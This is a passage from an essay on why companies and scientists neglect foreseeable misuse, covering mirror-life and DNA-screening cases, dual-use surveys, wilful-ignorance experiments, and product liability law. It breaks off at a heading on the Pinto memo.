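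Kate Adamala and John Glass, who build synthetic cells, started working towards mirror cells around 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they explain the appeal: mirror cells would hardly interact with normal molecules, so they would resist contamination and could produce drugs that the body does not break down. For the same reason, mirror bacteria might go unnoticed by immune systems and have no natural predators. Of all these cases, this one looks most like Duncker's box, because Adamala and Glass had regarded this property as an advantage until they learned how deadly it might be.

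In 1992, scientists wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and that anyone planning to make them should think about this first. Ireland notes in *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that the US National Science Foundation nevertheless awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. The same year, Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the foundation's biosecurity group had suggested looking into the risks.

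The relevant knowledge was also spread across different fields. Adamala has said that experts in immunology and biosafety thought of mirror cells as science fiction, while she assumed that the immune system would find a way to detect them. Immunologists and the people who could build the cells only began to share what they knew in 2023 and 2024. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had spent years working towards the technology, published a warning in *Science* and a 300-page technical report. Members of the group later wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

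People in other projects can also end a discussion early because they think something is unlikely. Tonix, a New York drug company, paid for a project that recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is probably extinct in nature. Tonix's head, Seth Lederman, told Michigan Public (2018) that success had seemed so unlikely that "maybe we didn't spend as much time as you might think" on the implications.

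The warning about mirror life could still prove a false alarm. A National Academies list of open questions mentions a "wide range of opinion" on how the immune system would respond. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that the biochemist Andrew Ellington has doubts about both the danger and raising the alarm so early. The law professor Hank Greely supports a moratorium, but said in Stanford Health Policy's *The Possible Peril of Engineered ‘Mirror Life’* that biology is "almost always more complicated than we think". Whoever is right, a grant for building mirror cells was a poor way to find out whether they are dangerous. A false alarm would do little harm, because few laboratories ever wanted to build such a cell.

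### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In 2023 a group led by Microsoft, including Bruce Wittmann and the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked whether new AI tools for designing proteins could produce harmful proteins that the software would miss. Some of the programs missed many of these designs.

Wittmann and colleagues privately alerted the software's makers and worked with them on improvements. By the time they published in October 2025, the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. They did all of this work on computers, and anyone who wants the sensitive data has to apply for it.

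The researchers looked for the weakness deliberately, without being prompted by an injury or an unexpected experimental result. They handled it the way software companies handle a security hole, fixing it before they published. That may be why it went so well. People in computer security have been paid for decades to think like attackers, while pest-control laboratories have no such tradition. Microsoft also had less to lose than Jackson and Ramshaw, because the faults were mostly in other people's software.

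As far as the published accounts show, routine safety reviewers were not the first to raise the danger in any of these cases. But these cases are famous, and dangers that reviewers catch early seldom become famous. One little-known example, mentioned in a survey report discussed below, is a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that the applicants reportedly withdrew after reviewers raised dual-use concerns.

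### What life scientists say about their own work

Surveys do not depend on which cases became famous. Greene, Relman and Palmer's *Unmet Expectations* (2025) compares misuse directly with ordinary accidents, which few other sources do. In early 2022 they surveyed researchers at one leading US university who alter DNA or RNA in living things, and kept 127 responses. They asked how often a typical scientist in the field should consider a given risk, and how often the respondent did.

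Most people fell short of their own standard, especially for misuse. Among students, postdocs and staff, 4 of 19 met it for laboratory accidents and 1 of 24 for deliberate misuse. The most common answer in this group was that they had never considered deliberate misuse. Similarly, 70% of respondents had received some training on accidents, but 13% had received any on deliberate misuse and 7% on the risk that published results might help someone do harm. Yet 82% agreed at least slightly that considering deliberate misuse was their responsibility, so indifference does not explain the gap. Most respondents felt that career pressures discouraged thinking about risks or made no difference.

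These figures come from very small groups, and most respondents worked with fairly harmless organisms, so some of them may have been right not to focus on misuse. People who were busy or uninterested probably ignored the invitation, and Greene and colleagues suspect that they would have done worse.

Awareness also varies by field. In the Swiss discussions described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, scientists who worked with dangerous infectious agents said that security was part of how they planned their experiments. Participants thought awareness was low in other fields, even among biosafety officers. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals fits this pattern, since its staff thought security was a matter for people who did laboratory work. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research from at least eight countries, including Kenya, Israel and Ukraine,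 that found little awareness of dual-use threats among practising life scientists.

Journals were not much better prepared. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey sent to 400 life science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor apparently thought a dual-use policy would mean using two methods of peer review.

In an older and much larger survey, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited 10,000 life scientists in 2007 to complete a questionnaire, and 15.7% did. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* reports that 16% of those doing research considered their work dual-use. Of the 82 people who said that their work fell into one of the seven categories that government advisers had singled out for possible review, 30% did not consider it dual-use. Some may have failed to see the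 danger, while others may have disagreed with the categories, which the advisers regarded as only a first filter.

But 260 respondents, or 15% of those who answered the question, had changed their research because of concerns about bioterrorism. Most often they had become more careful about whom they discussed it with, and 69 had decided against a particular project or experiment. This surprised most of the committee in charge. At a biosecurity forum in 2008, 43 of 59 attendees had guessed that fewer than ten US life scientists had made such changes. Experts on misuse can evidently underestimate how much thought others give to it, partly because experiments that are never done don't produce papers.

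The low response rate makes it hard to generalise, as the committee's chair, Ronald Atlas, acknowledged in the Federation of American Scientists' *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released*. People who worry about bioterrorism were probably more likely to answer. Atlas also thought some of the changes might be overreactions. His examples, quoted in Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness*, were breaking off collaborations and keeping foreigners out of laboratories.

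### Oversight and its costs

According to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, US policy defines dual-use research of concern by what "can be reasonably anticipated" on current understanding. Like the similar idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse, this definition lets reviewers act only on what somebody anticipates. The rules also depend largely on government funding, which now pays for less than half of life science research. They did not cover the horsepox project because a company financed it.

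Many scientists think oversight already goes too far. One respondent to the 2007 survey predicted that formal review would "hamper a great deal of innocent research without materially advancing our safety". There is some evidence for the first half of this prediction. The National Academies describes a separate survey on the stricter US rules for handling dangerous pathogens, in which all 28 respondents said they had dropped at least one project because of the rules. The group was small and perhaps annoyed by the rules, but the projects it dropped were real. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, argues that experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous can sometimes provide clear answers that are "not available from other sources". Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025) presents his case that pandemics always surprise us and that such work could reduce the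 surprise.

The critics can also point out that reviewers rarely find anything. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use concerns. Authors modified four, and two more went unpublished because their authors would not give full methods. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes a similar record at the NIH, where the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases reportedly said that the agency had never, in recent decades, concluded afterwards that a piece of research should not have been funded or published. Dangerous research may be rare, or reviewers may not know what to look for, since the official frameworks did not explain how to weigh possible harms against possible benefits. The mousepox proposal passed two committees, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. But if six papers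 in 16,000 is close to the true rate, a lengthy review of every project would waste an enormous amount of time.

Much of the disagreement is about long reviews, but people can imagine misuse without one. Greene and colleagues suggest a short checklist for every project, such as one from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, with closer study only for the few that raise a concern. Their survey also suggests using it early, while a study is being designed. On a five-point scale, scientists rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.39 during design and 3.29 by the time they were writing the study up, which is the stage at which the H5N1 teams had their argument.

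## Why it can pay an organisation not to look

A short checklist costs very little, but a serious study of how people might misuse a product takes skilled staff and may delay the launch. The company pays for the staff and the delay, while people outside it may get most of the benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to launch a product with a 2% chance of leading to a misuse disaster that would do $500 million of damage. (All figures here are invented.) The expected harm is $10 million. A study of the misuse would cost $3 million, including the cost of delay. It would have a 60% chance of finding the problem, and a fix would then make the disaster 70% less likely. On average, the study would prevent $4.2 million of harm (0.6 × 0.7 × $10 million). Society would gain more than the study costs, so the company ought to do it.

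If the company expects to bear only a quarter of the harm, the study costs it $3 million and saves it $1.05 million, a net loss of almost $2 million. The study pays for itself only if the company bears more than about 71% of the harm ($3 million divided by $4.2 million). The harm it does not bear is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide. Staff could therefore have foreseen this misuse and still not have investigated it.

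A company may bear only a quarter of the harm because most victims never sue, or can't prove which product hurt them. It may also be too small to pay, as when a company worth $125 million causes $500 million of damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell's economics dictionary entry *liability for accidents* (2008) covers it. Such a company has even less reason to look for a fix that would make the disaster smaller rather than rarer, because $150 million of damage would still bankrupt it.

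The example assumes that the fix is free. If the fix cost $2 million, the company would not make it even if somebody else had paid for the study, because the fix would save the company only $1.75 million, a quarter of the $7 million of harm avoided. If the company knew this in advance, it would have no use for the study's findings.

The 2% is also a guess, and improving the estimate may require a study. Managers who put the chance at 1% would expect the study to prevent $2.1 million of harm, so they would not pay $3 million for it even if they bore the whole loss. They could be right, since some products do not justify a study that expensive. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a written study will later help plaintiffs in a lawsuit.

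### Customers, reputation and insurance

A quarter may be too low, because an unsafe product can cost a company money even when nobody sues. Customers who know about a danger will pay less or go elsewhere, and a company that hopes to sell to them again has more to lose. According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), the economists Steven Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in 2010 that the law should make firms pay only for harm to third parties. But many victims of misuse are third parties, such as people stalkers track with AirTags, so even on this view the market does not protect them.

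Reputation can protect third parties if a scandal drives away customers who were never in danger themselves. In the worked example, the company would start looking if a disaster also cost it more than about $232 million in future profits. This could happen to a large company that pays little because few victims sue. Losing future profits makes no difference to the company worth $125 million, which would already have lost everything. The damage to a company's reputation also depends on whom the public blames, and people who read about a stalking case may well blame only the stalker.

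An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to make companies study the danger. It can require a study, or charge less to companies that have done one, provided it can check what they did. But it may charge more if the results are bad, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2015), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, call classification risk. Information about a danger lowers the expected cost of accidents, but classification risk may make its overall value negative, even to society.

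A duty to publish the results can also discourage studies. In Polinsky and Shavell's model (*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2012), firms learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about anything unfavourable. Mandatory disclosure benefits consumers by telling them whatever the firms know, but it may also lead firms to learn less.

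These pressures are probably strongest on a large company whose own customers are the people at risk, and they seem weakest on a small company whose product lets customers hurt other people.

### Competition and the cost of delay

Suppose $1 million of the $3 million is for staff and the other $2 million is the cost of launching late. If a rival launches a similar product on time, it takes customers worth another $2 million, so looking costs the first company $5 million. That is more than the $4.2 million of harm prevented, so even a company that bore all of the harm would launch without a study.

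The rival gains the extra $2 million, so society does not lose it. If both companies did the study, neither would lose customers to the other. If each also bore all of the harm its own product does, each would be $1.2 million better off than if neither had looked. But a company that skipped the study while its rival did one would be $2 million better off. Each therefore does better by skipping it, whatever the other does. A rule that bound both companies would solve the problem, but a company that promised on its own to do the study would only lose customers.

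Competition can have this effect on a single decision, without any gradual drift in standards. The effect is weaker in markets where being first matters little, because a careful company loses few customers by waiting and may win some by advertising its safety.

### Choosing not to know

A company may decline to look for misuse because looking is expensive. But people also turn down free information if it might oblige them to give something up. Avoiding available information about the harm one's actions may do is called wilful ignorance.

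Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, devised the standard experiment. One participant chooses between two options, and the choice also determines what an anonymous partner gets. The game has two versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the partner | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the partner |
| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the partner | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the partner |

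*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment with two versions of a game. In version 1, the chooser can take $6, or take $5 so that the partner gets $4 more. Among participants who knew they were playing version 1, 74% gave up the dollar. Other participants knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button to find out which one they were in. Clicking was free, yet 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among the participants who clicked and found themselves in version 1, only 25% took it.

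Ignorance works as an excuse here because a chooser who has not clicked can expect the partner to get $3 on average from either option, so taking the $6 looks harmless. The chooser still has to justify not clicking. A product manager who never asked for a misuse study is in a similar position, since launching may be quite reasonable given what he knows. Spiekermann also mentions a more charitable reading, that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help.

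*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total. When people could choose whether to see the information, about 40% avoided it, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than in groups that received it automatically. Some of the 40% were probably lazy or confused. But members of the team report in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that people who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who got it without asking. If people had asked at random, the two groups should have behaved alike. The difference is good evidence that some of the ignorance was deliberate, though it does not show how much.

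The rate of avoidance also varies. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) looked at 14 of the studies and found rates from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%. Fewer people avoid information when it is cheap or when being fair costs them less, and more avoid it under time pressure. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose whether to look. It was lowest when they were shown the information unless they declined it. Researchers found no effect in some Norwegian samples and donation experiments, and it is not clear why.

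A product team works under most of the conditions that encourage ignorance. Misuse goes unexamined by default, the deadline is close, and getting the information takes much more effort than a click. Raising a possible misuse together with a possible fix might help. In work by Anca Balietti and colleagues, which the University of Zurich summarised in 2026, people were more willing to face bad news if they believed they could do something about it.

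### From anonymous pairs to companies

These games don't show that 40% of companies avoid looking for misuse. The participants are strangers who never meet, and not even the researchers know who chose what. Employees are not anonymous to their colleagues, and a judge may one day ask them what they knew. Some are employed to look for misuse. The researchers also tell participants exactly what they might find out, whereas the scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had no suspicion that they could have avoided confirming.

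Ignorance is also easier to maintain in a company than in a laboratory experiment. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (2022) stresses the division of labour, hierarchy and culture, and describes how people actively avoid learning about matters relevant to their own professional roles. A manager can assume that the question belongs to another department, whereas a participant in an experiment has to ignore a button on the screen that would reveal the information.

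Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) describes an experiment closer to office work. Participants played loan officers who decided which of two unemployed borrowers would get a real $10,000 loan. An AI had already rated one borrower low-risk and the other high-risk. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% of those who could also see an explanation of the ratings chose to do so. The explanations could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, and participants who learned this were more likely to overrule it.

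Some participants earned more if the borrower repaid the loan. They were more eager than the others to see the ratings but more likely to skip the explanations, by about ten percentage points when the experiment drew attention to fairness audits. The effect faded when Chan hid the demographic details or presented the explanations as purely financial. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch has a similar reason to want the sales forecast but not the misuse study.

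A second experiment by Chan suggests a more innocent reason for some of this. The task raised no moral question, and an explanation would have helped participants make better use of something they already knew about the borrower. Participants did not see this and offered less money for the explanation. Companies may likewise skip some misuse studies because nobody realises how useful they would be.

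In a study outside the laboratory, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster (2026) found that wilful ignorance about farming practices led people to eat more intensively farmed meat in university canteens. People who preferred to avoid the evidence reacted particularly strongly when they saw it, but the effect disappeared within two weeks. The effect of a single briefing on misuse might fade as quickly.

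### Ethical fading

Chan's loan officers seem to have sensed a moral question and avoided it. People can also stop noticing the moral question. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that self-deception makes the ethical side of a decision fade, so that the decision may look like an ordinary business or engineering matter.

Tenbrunsel and Messick name four things that make self-deception easier, all of which could affect a product team. One is euphemism, since staff who talk about "edge cases" need not picture a victim. Another is the slippery slope, where each decision differs only slightly from the last. People also misjudge what causes harm, which is tempting with misuse because there is always a misuser to blame. Finally, people see events from their own point of view and know that they meant well. Tenbrunsel and Messick expect ethics training to achieve little if it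 ignores these habits.

Penalties can make ethical fading worse. Cooley's *Ethical Fading*, an article from a law firm, quotes Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel on an experiment in which people who faced a possible fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than people who faced none. The possible fine made people see the choice as a financial decision rather than an ethical dilemma. In the worked example, a penalty that raised the company's share of the harm from a quarter to a half would make the study worth $2.1 million to the company, which is still less than the study's cost. The staff might also feel that the company was paying for whatever harm it did. If people react this way, a penalty has to be big enough to work on financial grounds alone.

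Chan's participants, however, were less inclined to avoid explanations that looked financial, presumably because these did not threaten their consciences. If a manager describes misuse as a business risk, colleagues may therefore be more willing to study it and less troubled by what they learn.

### Shared denial

Staff also influence one another. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group of people who work on a joint project and all receive the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop, or deny it and carry on. Those who deny it enjoy their hopes for longer but waste effort.

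Whether a person prefers denial depends on what the others do. Let θH be the value of carrying on when the news is good, and θL its value when the news is bad. If θL is above zero, colleagues who ignore the bad news still do some good, which makes the news easier to face. If θL is below zero, they are making things worse, and anyone who faces the facts also has to face the damage their colleagues are doing. Denial then becomes more attractive as it spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, provided that its members value hope to a middling degree, when

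(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the probability of good news, and 1 − α is the degree to which each person's result depends on the others' efforts. Suppose, for illustration, that θH is 10 and θL is −5. If good news has a 90% chance, the left side is 1.5, and the condition holds if 1 − α exceeds 0.3. If good news has a 50% chance, the left side is 7.5, and the condition cannot hold because the right side is at most 5. Rare disasters are therefore the easiest for groups to deny together. Bénabou expects the problem mainly with new and complex technologies that usually make money but occasionally fail terribly, and in groups whose members can't easily leave. In a hierarchy, denial spreads downwards because a leader's mistakes do the most damage to everyone else.

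When Bénabou wrote, there was no formal study of this mechanism inside a firm. He relied on case studies and official investigations, including ones on NASA and on Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's shares. Most never sold these shares, though they could have at nearly any point. This suggests that they really believed in the company, since anyone who doubted it would have sold.

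Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, tested a related model, in which people decide whether to learn the news at all. They told 465 participants, in groups of about 27, that they might have to listen to recorded screams at the end of the session. Participants could find out immediately whether the screams were coming, or wait. Each person who found out immediately made any screams slightly quieter for the whole group. When participants heard that 80% of an earlier group had preferred to wait, 33% waited, compared with 24% when they heard that only 20% had.

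On average, participants were therefore more likely to choose ignorance when others did. But only about 40% let others' choices affect their own, and half of these did the opposite of the crowd. Another 42% always wanted to know. In simulations by Sonderegger and colleagues, raising the share of people who always avoid information from 10% to 20%, in groups otherwise made up of people who follow the crowd, increased the median rate of ignorance from 22% to 100%.

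Bénabou's mechanism requires that members of a group suffer from one another's mistakes, so it could explain why employees ignore a misuse that might bankrupt their employer. When the victims are strangers and the company pays for little of the harm, one employee's denial doesn't threaten anyone's job or pension, so there is less reason for it to spread. The worked example and the game with the button explain that kind of neglect better. Making a company pay for more of the harm gives it a stronger reason to investigate, but if the sums could threaten its survival, staff may also have a reason to ignore the misuse.

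## How product liability law demands misuse analysis and also discourages it

Lawsuits are one of the main ways to make a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. In the United States and the European Union, a maker can owe compensation for harm from misuse it should have foreseen, even if nobody there thought about it, so ignoring misuse is a legal risk. But a company's lawyers also know that if it studies a misuse and then leaves the product unchanged, it has created evidence against itself.

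### What makers have to foresee

US product liability is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. Many judges follow the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 402A of the Restatement Second, from 1965, made sellers liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous products however careful they had been. Under the official comments, sellers were not liable for injuries caused by abnormal handling, such as knocking a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off. But a seller who had reason to expect danger from a particular use might have to warn about it.

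Section 2 of the 1998 Restatement Third sets separate standards for manufacturing, design and warning defects. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Under the comments, foreseeable misuse counts in this comparison. Sellers are also treated as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so skipping that testing should not help a company avoid compensating a victim.

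Adler and Popper (2019) stress in *The Misuse of Product Misuse* that a use can be foreseeable without being sensible. Trimming low brush with a power mower is careless, but a maker can easily foresee it, so the injured gardener may still have a claim. In most states the user's carelessness reduces the damages, and Adler and Popper cite a case about sauna equipment in which the court cut the damages by 35%. A claim commonly fails if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse.

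Adler was then a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator, and the article argues against making it easier for companies to blame customers. Adler and Popper rely on research finding that most accidents come from ordinary lapses such as forgetfulness and distraction, which harsh treatment won't prevent. Their argument is persuasive for mowers but applies less to products that people use to hurt someone else.

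The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Courts must consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which, according to the recitals, includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced if a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a security hole, helped cause the damage. If a company doesn't hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

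### Perfume, tyres, fertiliser and cars

In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenage girl in Maryland poured cologne on a lit candle to scent it. The cologne, which was mostly alcohol, caught fire and burned her friend Nancy Moran. The bottle carried no warning about fire. Maryland's highest court restored the jury's verdict in Moran's favour. It held that Fabergé only had to foresee that cologne in a home would sometimes end up near a flame, not that someone would pour it on a candle. The judges also noted that adding a few words to a label costs very little.

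In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a federal appeals court held Goodyear and Ford liable for inadequate warnings after a tyre on a new Mercury Cougar lost its tread at more than 100 miles an hour. The driver, who had been drinking, died in the crash. Goodyear had shown the tyre to be safe only up to 85 miles an hour. Ford, which made the car, had marketed it on its performance, but the warning in the owner's manual did not tell drivers whether these tyres were suitable for high speeds. The judges thought that people who buy a powerful car could plainly be expected to speed, even though it was illegal. Advertising can evidently make a misuse foreseeable as well as help to define a product's intended use.

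Courts have been more reluctant to hold manufacturers liable when the misuser is a serious criminal. In 1993, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in New York with explosives made from fertiliser ingredients, killing six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued several fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have made their products harder to turn into a bomb. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It reasoned that the products were not dangerous until the bombers transformed them, and that a few earlier bombings, spread over decades and mostly abroad, had not made such an attack reasonably foreseeable.

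This reasoning seems weak on whether the companies could have foreseen an attack, since a fertiliser bomb had blown up a University of Wisconsin building in 1970 and a competent fertiliser company could have imagined another. It is stronger on what the companies should have done, because millions of farmers used the same products harmlessly and any change to the chemistry would have affected all of them.

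The Hyundai and Kia litigation shows that a crime by a stranger does not always free the manufacturer from liability. For about a decade, the two companies sold many US models without immobilisers, electronic devices that stop a car from starting without its own key. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, found that immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two companies' 2015 models and 96% of other manufacturers'. Canada already required them. Around 2021, videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media, thefts soared, and some of the stolen cars were in fatal crashes.

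Owners sued, and so did cities that had to pay for the extra policing. In November 2023 Judge James Selna, in California, let most of the cities' claims go forward, reasoning that theft was a foreseeable result of leaving out a standard protection. He did not decide whether the companies were liable. In December 2025 the companies settled with 35 states, promising immobilisers on all future US cars and a free repair for millions of older ones.

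The difference from *Arcadian* is partly that car theft is common and bombing is rare, and partly that Hyundai and Kia could have bought a solution their competitors were already using. To predict what a court will expect, a maker should therefore ask the questions a misuse study answers, which include how often a misuse happens and what stopping it would cost, as well as whether anyone could have imagined it.

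### Snapchat, Grindr and Section 230

Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has given online companies in the United States an extra defence. It prevents courts from treating a website or app as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Congress was thinking of cases such as defamatory posts on message boards, but companies have also used the law against claims about the design of their products.

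In October 2016, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began impersonating him on the dating app Grindr. Through fake profiles, the former boyfriend sent more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace, telling some of them that any resistance was part of the game. Herrick and people helping him complained to Grindr about a hundred times and got automated replies. Herrick sued over the app's design, which had no effective way to keep abusers off. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of these claims under Section 230. The former boyfriend had written the profiles that led to the harm, so holding Grindr responsible for failing to stop them would have meant treating it as their publisher.

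If Herrick's claim had been about a physical product, a hundred complaints would have been strong evidence of foreseeable misuse. Grindr won without having to show that it had investigated any of them. A company in that position has little legal reason to study impersonation, although its users may give it other reasons.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) had the opposite outcome. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents said that many users believed the app would reward them for going over 100, and that Snap knew about earlier crashes, news stories and a petition. The appeals court in California ruled that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were accusing Snap of designing a dangerous feature,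 which it could have changed without checking anything its users posted. Snap could still contest whether the filter had caused the crash. It removed the filter a few weeks after the ruling.

The two decisions are hard to distinguish, since Herrick had also complained about missing features. Plaintiffs now try to present their cases as being about design, as in the suits by families against OpenAI and the social media cases against Meta. In August 2026 an appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal in a suit by state attorneys general and refused to postpone the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026). As Section 230's protection narrows, online companies have more reason to study misuse but also to worry about who will read the results.

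### When ignorance is a defence

Steven Shavell asked in 1992 whether liability makes companies gather the right amount of information about risk. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary of his results and those of a companion paper with Louis Kaplow, strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount, at least in a simple model without insurance. A negligence rule may lead them to gather too much or too little, depending on how courts define negligence.

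An example with invented numbers shows why. A product has an even chance of attracting a certain misuse. If it does, the expected harm is $10 million, which a safeguard that costs $3 million would reduce to $6 million. If it does not, there is no harm. A study would reveal which is the case.

Without the study, the best choice is to leave the safeguard out, at an expected cost of $5 million (half of $10 million). Fitting it anyway would cost $6 million on average, including the harm it fails to prevent. With the study, the company fits the safeguard only where it is useful, and the expected cost falls to $4.5 million (the average of $3 million and $6 million). The study is worth the difference, $500,000, to society. Under strict liability the company pays for all the harm, so the study is worth the same amount to the company.

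Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose judges assess reasonable care by the true danger, whether or not the company knew it. Without a study, the company always fits the safeguard, since $3 million buys complete protection from lawsuits. With a study, it fits the safeguard half the time and spends $1.5 million on average. It would therefore pay up to $1.5 million for the study, three times its value to society.

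Suppose judges look only at what the company knew. Without the study, the company acts reasonably by leaving the safeguard out, so it spends nothing and owes no damages. With the study, it has an even chance of having to spend $3 million. The study therefore makes it $1.5 million worse off on average, even if someone else pays for it, so the company's lawyer should advise against it.

Judges can avoid both errors by also asking whether a reasonable company would have done the study. A company would then be negligent for skipping the study if it cost less than $500,000. The Restatement Third comes close to this by treating sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. This approach also makes the advantage of strict liability smaller in practice than in the model. US courts often call liability for a bad design strict, but a test based on foreseeable risks and reasonable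 alternatives works much like negligence.

Strict liability also works only if the company pays, and it will not pay if most victims never sue. Even under this rule, insurance can make a cautious company prefer ignorance, because of the classification risk that Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe.

Compensatory damages give companies a fair reason to study misuse. Punitive damages discourage such study, because many states allow them only for something like malice or the conscious disregard of a known danger. A company that should have known about a misuse pays for the harm, but it may pay many times more if it did know, and its own study is the best proof that it knew.

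### What mock jurors did with a risk analysis

Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) reported an experiment on whether jurors punish companies for having calculated the costs and benefits of a safety measure. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about fatal car accidents. In the main versions, the maker had decided against a change to the electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths and cost $40 million, or $400 a car. A court had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and the participants had to decide whether to add punitive damages.

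Each group read a different account of how the company had made its decision. The table uses figures from *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015). The last two rows come from a follow-up with 206 people.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
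| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as the US road safety agency did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis explained to jurors, with examples of safety improvements from earlier ones | 76% | $1 million |

The company made the same choice in every version. The change cost $4 million per life saved, so it failed the company's own test in both of the main versions with an analysis. Using the government's higher value of life, $3 million, should have counted in the company's favour, but the median award was ten times as high as when the company did no analysis. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million served as an anchor, which jurors felt they had to exceed if the company was to take more notice of safety.

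If this is right, part of the penalty was for writing down a price for a life, which most studies of stalking or fraud never do. The experiment can't show how jurors would treat a memo that simply described a misuse and how common it was. The participants also decided alone, from a short written summary, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. In the last row, a good explanation brought the median award back to where it was without an analysis, which is encouraging for companies. Instructions from the judge may help less, since mock jurors in Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

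Viscusi attributed the higher awards to hindsight, arguing that jurors compare a death with the price of a cheap part and forget all the cars that never crashed. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the results but doubted this explanation. Every participant in Viscusi's experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight cannot explain why some groups awarded more than others. Viscusi also had no evidence that the groups with higher awards thought the accident had been more likely. The company's reason for its decision differed between groups, and people may think it worse to trade a life for money knowingly than through carelessness.

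MacCoun also questioned Viscusi's preferred solution of giving juries a much smaller role. Judges would probably replace them, and studies have found hindsight bias in judges too. Groups are somewhat less prone to it than individuals, so a jury's deliberation might cancel out any advantage a judge has.

MacCoun's argument about hindsight is the stronger one. Which explanation is right makes no difference to a company deciding whether to commission a study, because the expected award is higher either way, but it matters more for reform. If jurors are misjudging probability, keeping misleading evidence from them can correct the mistake. But if they are expressing a moral judgement about choices a company made knowingly, hiding the evidence of what it knew prevents them from making that judgement.

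### The Pinto memo and General Motors' list of words

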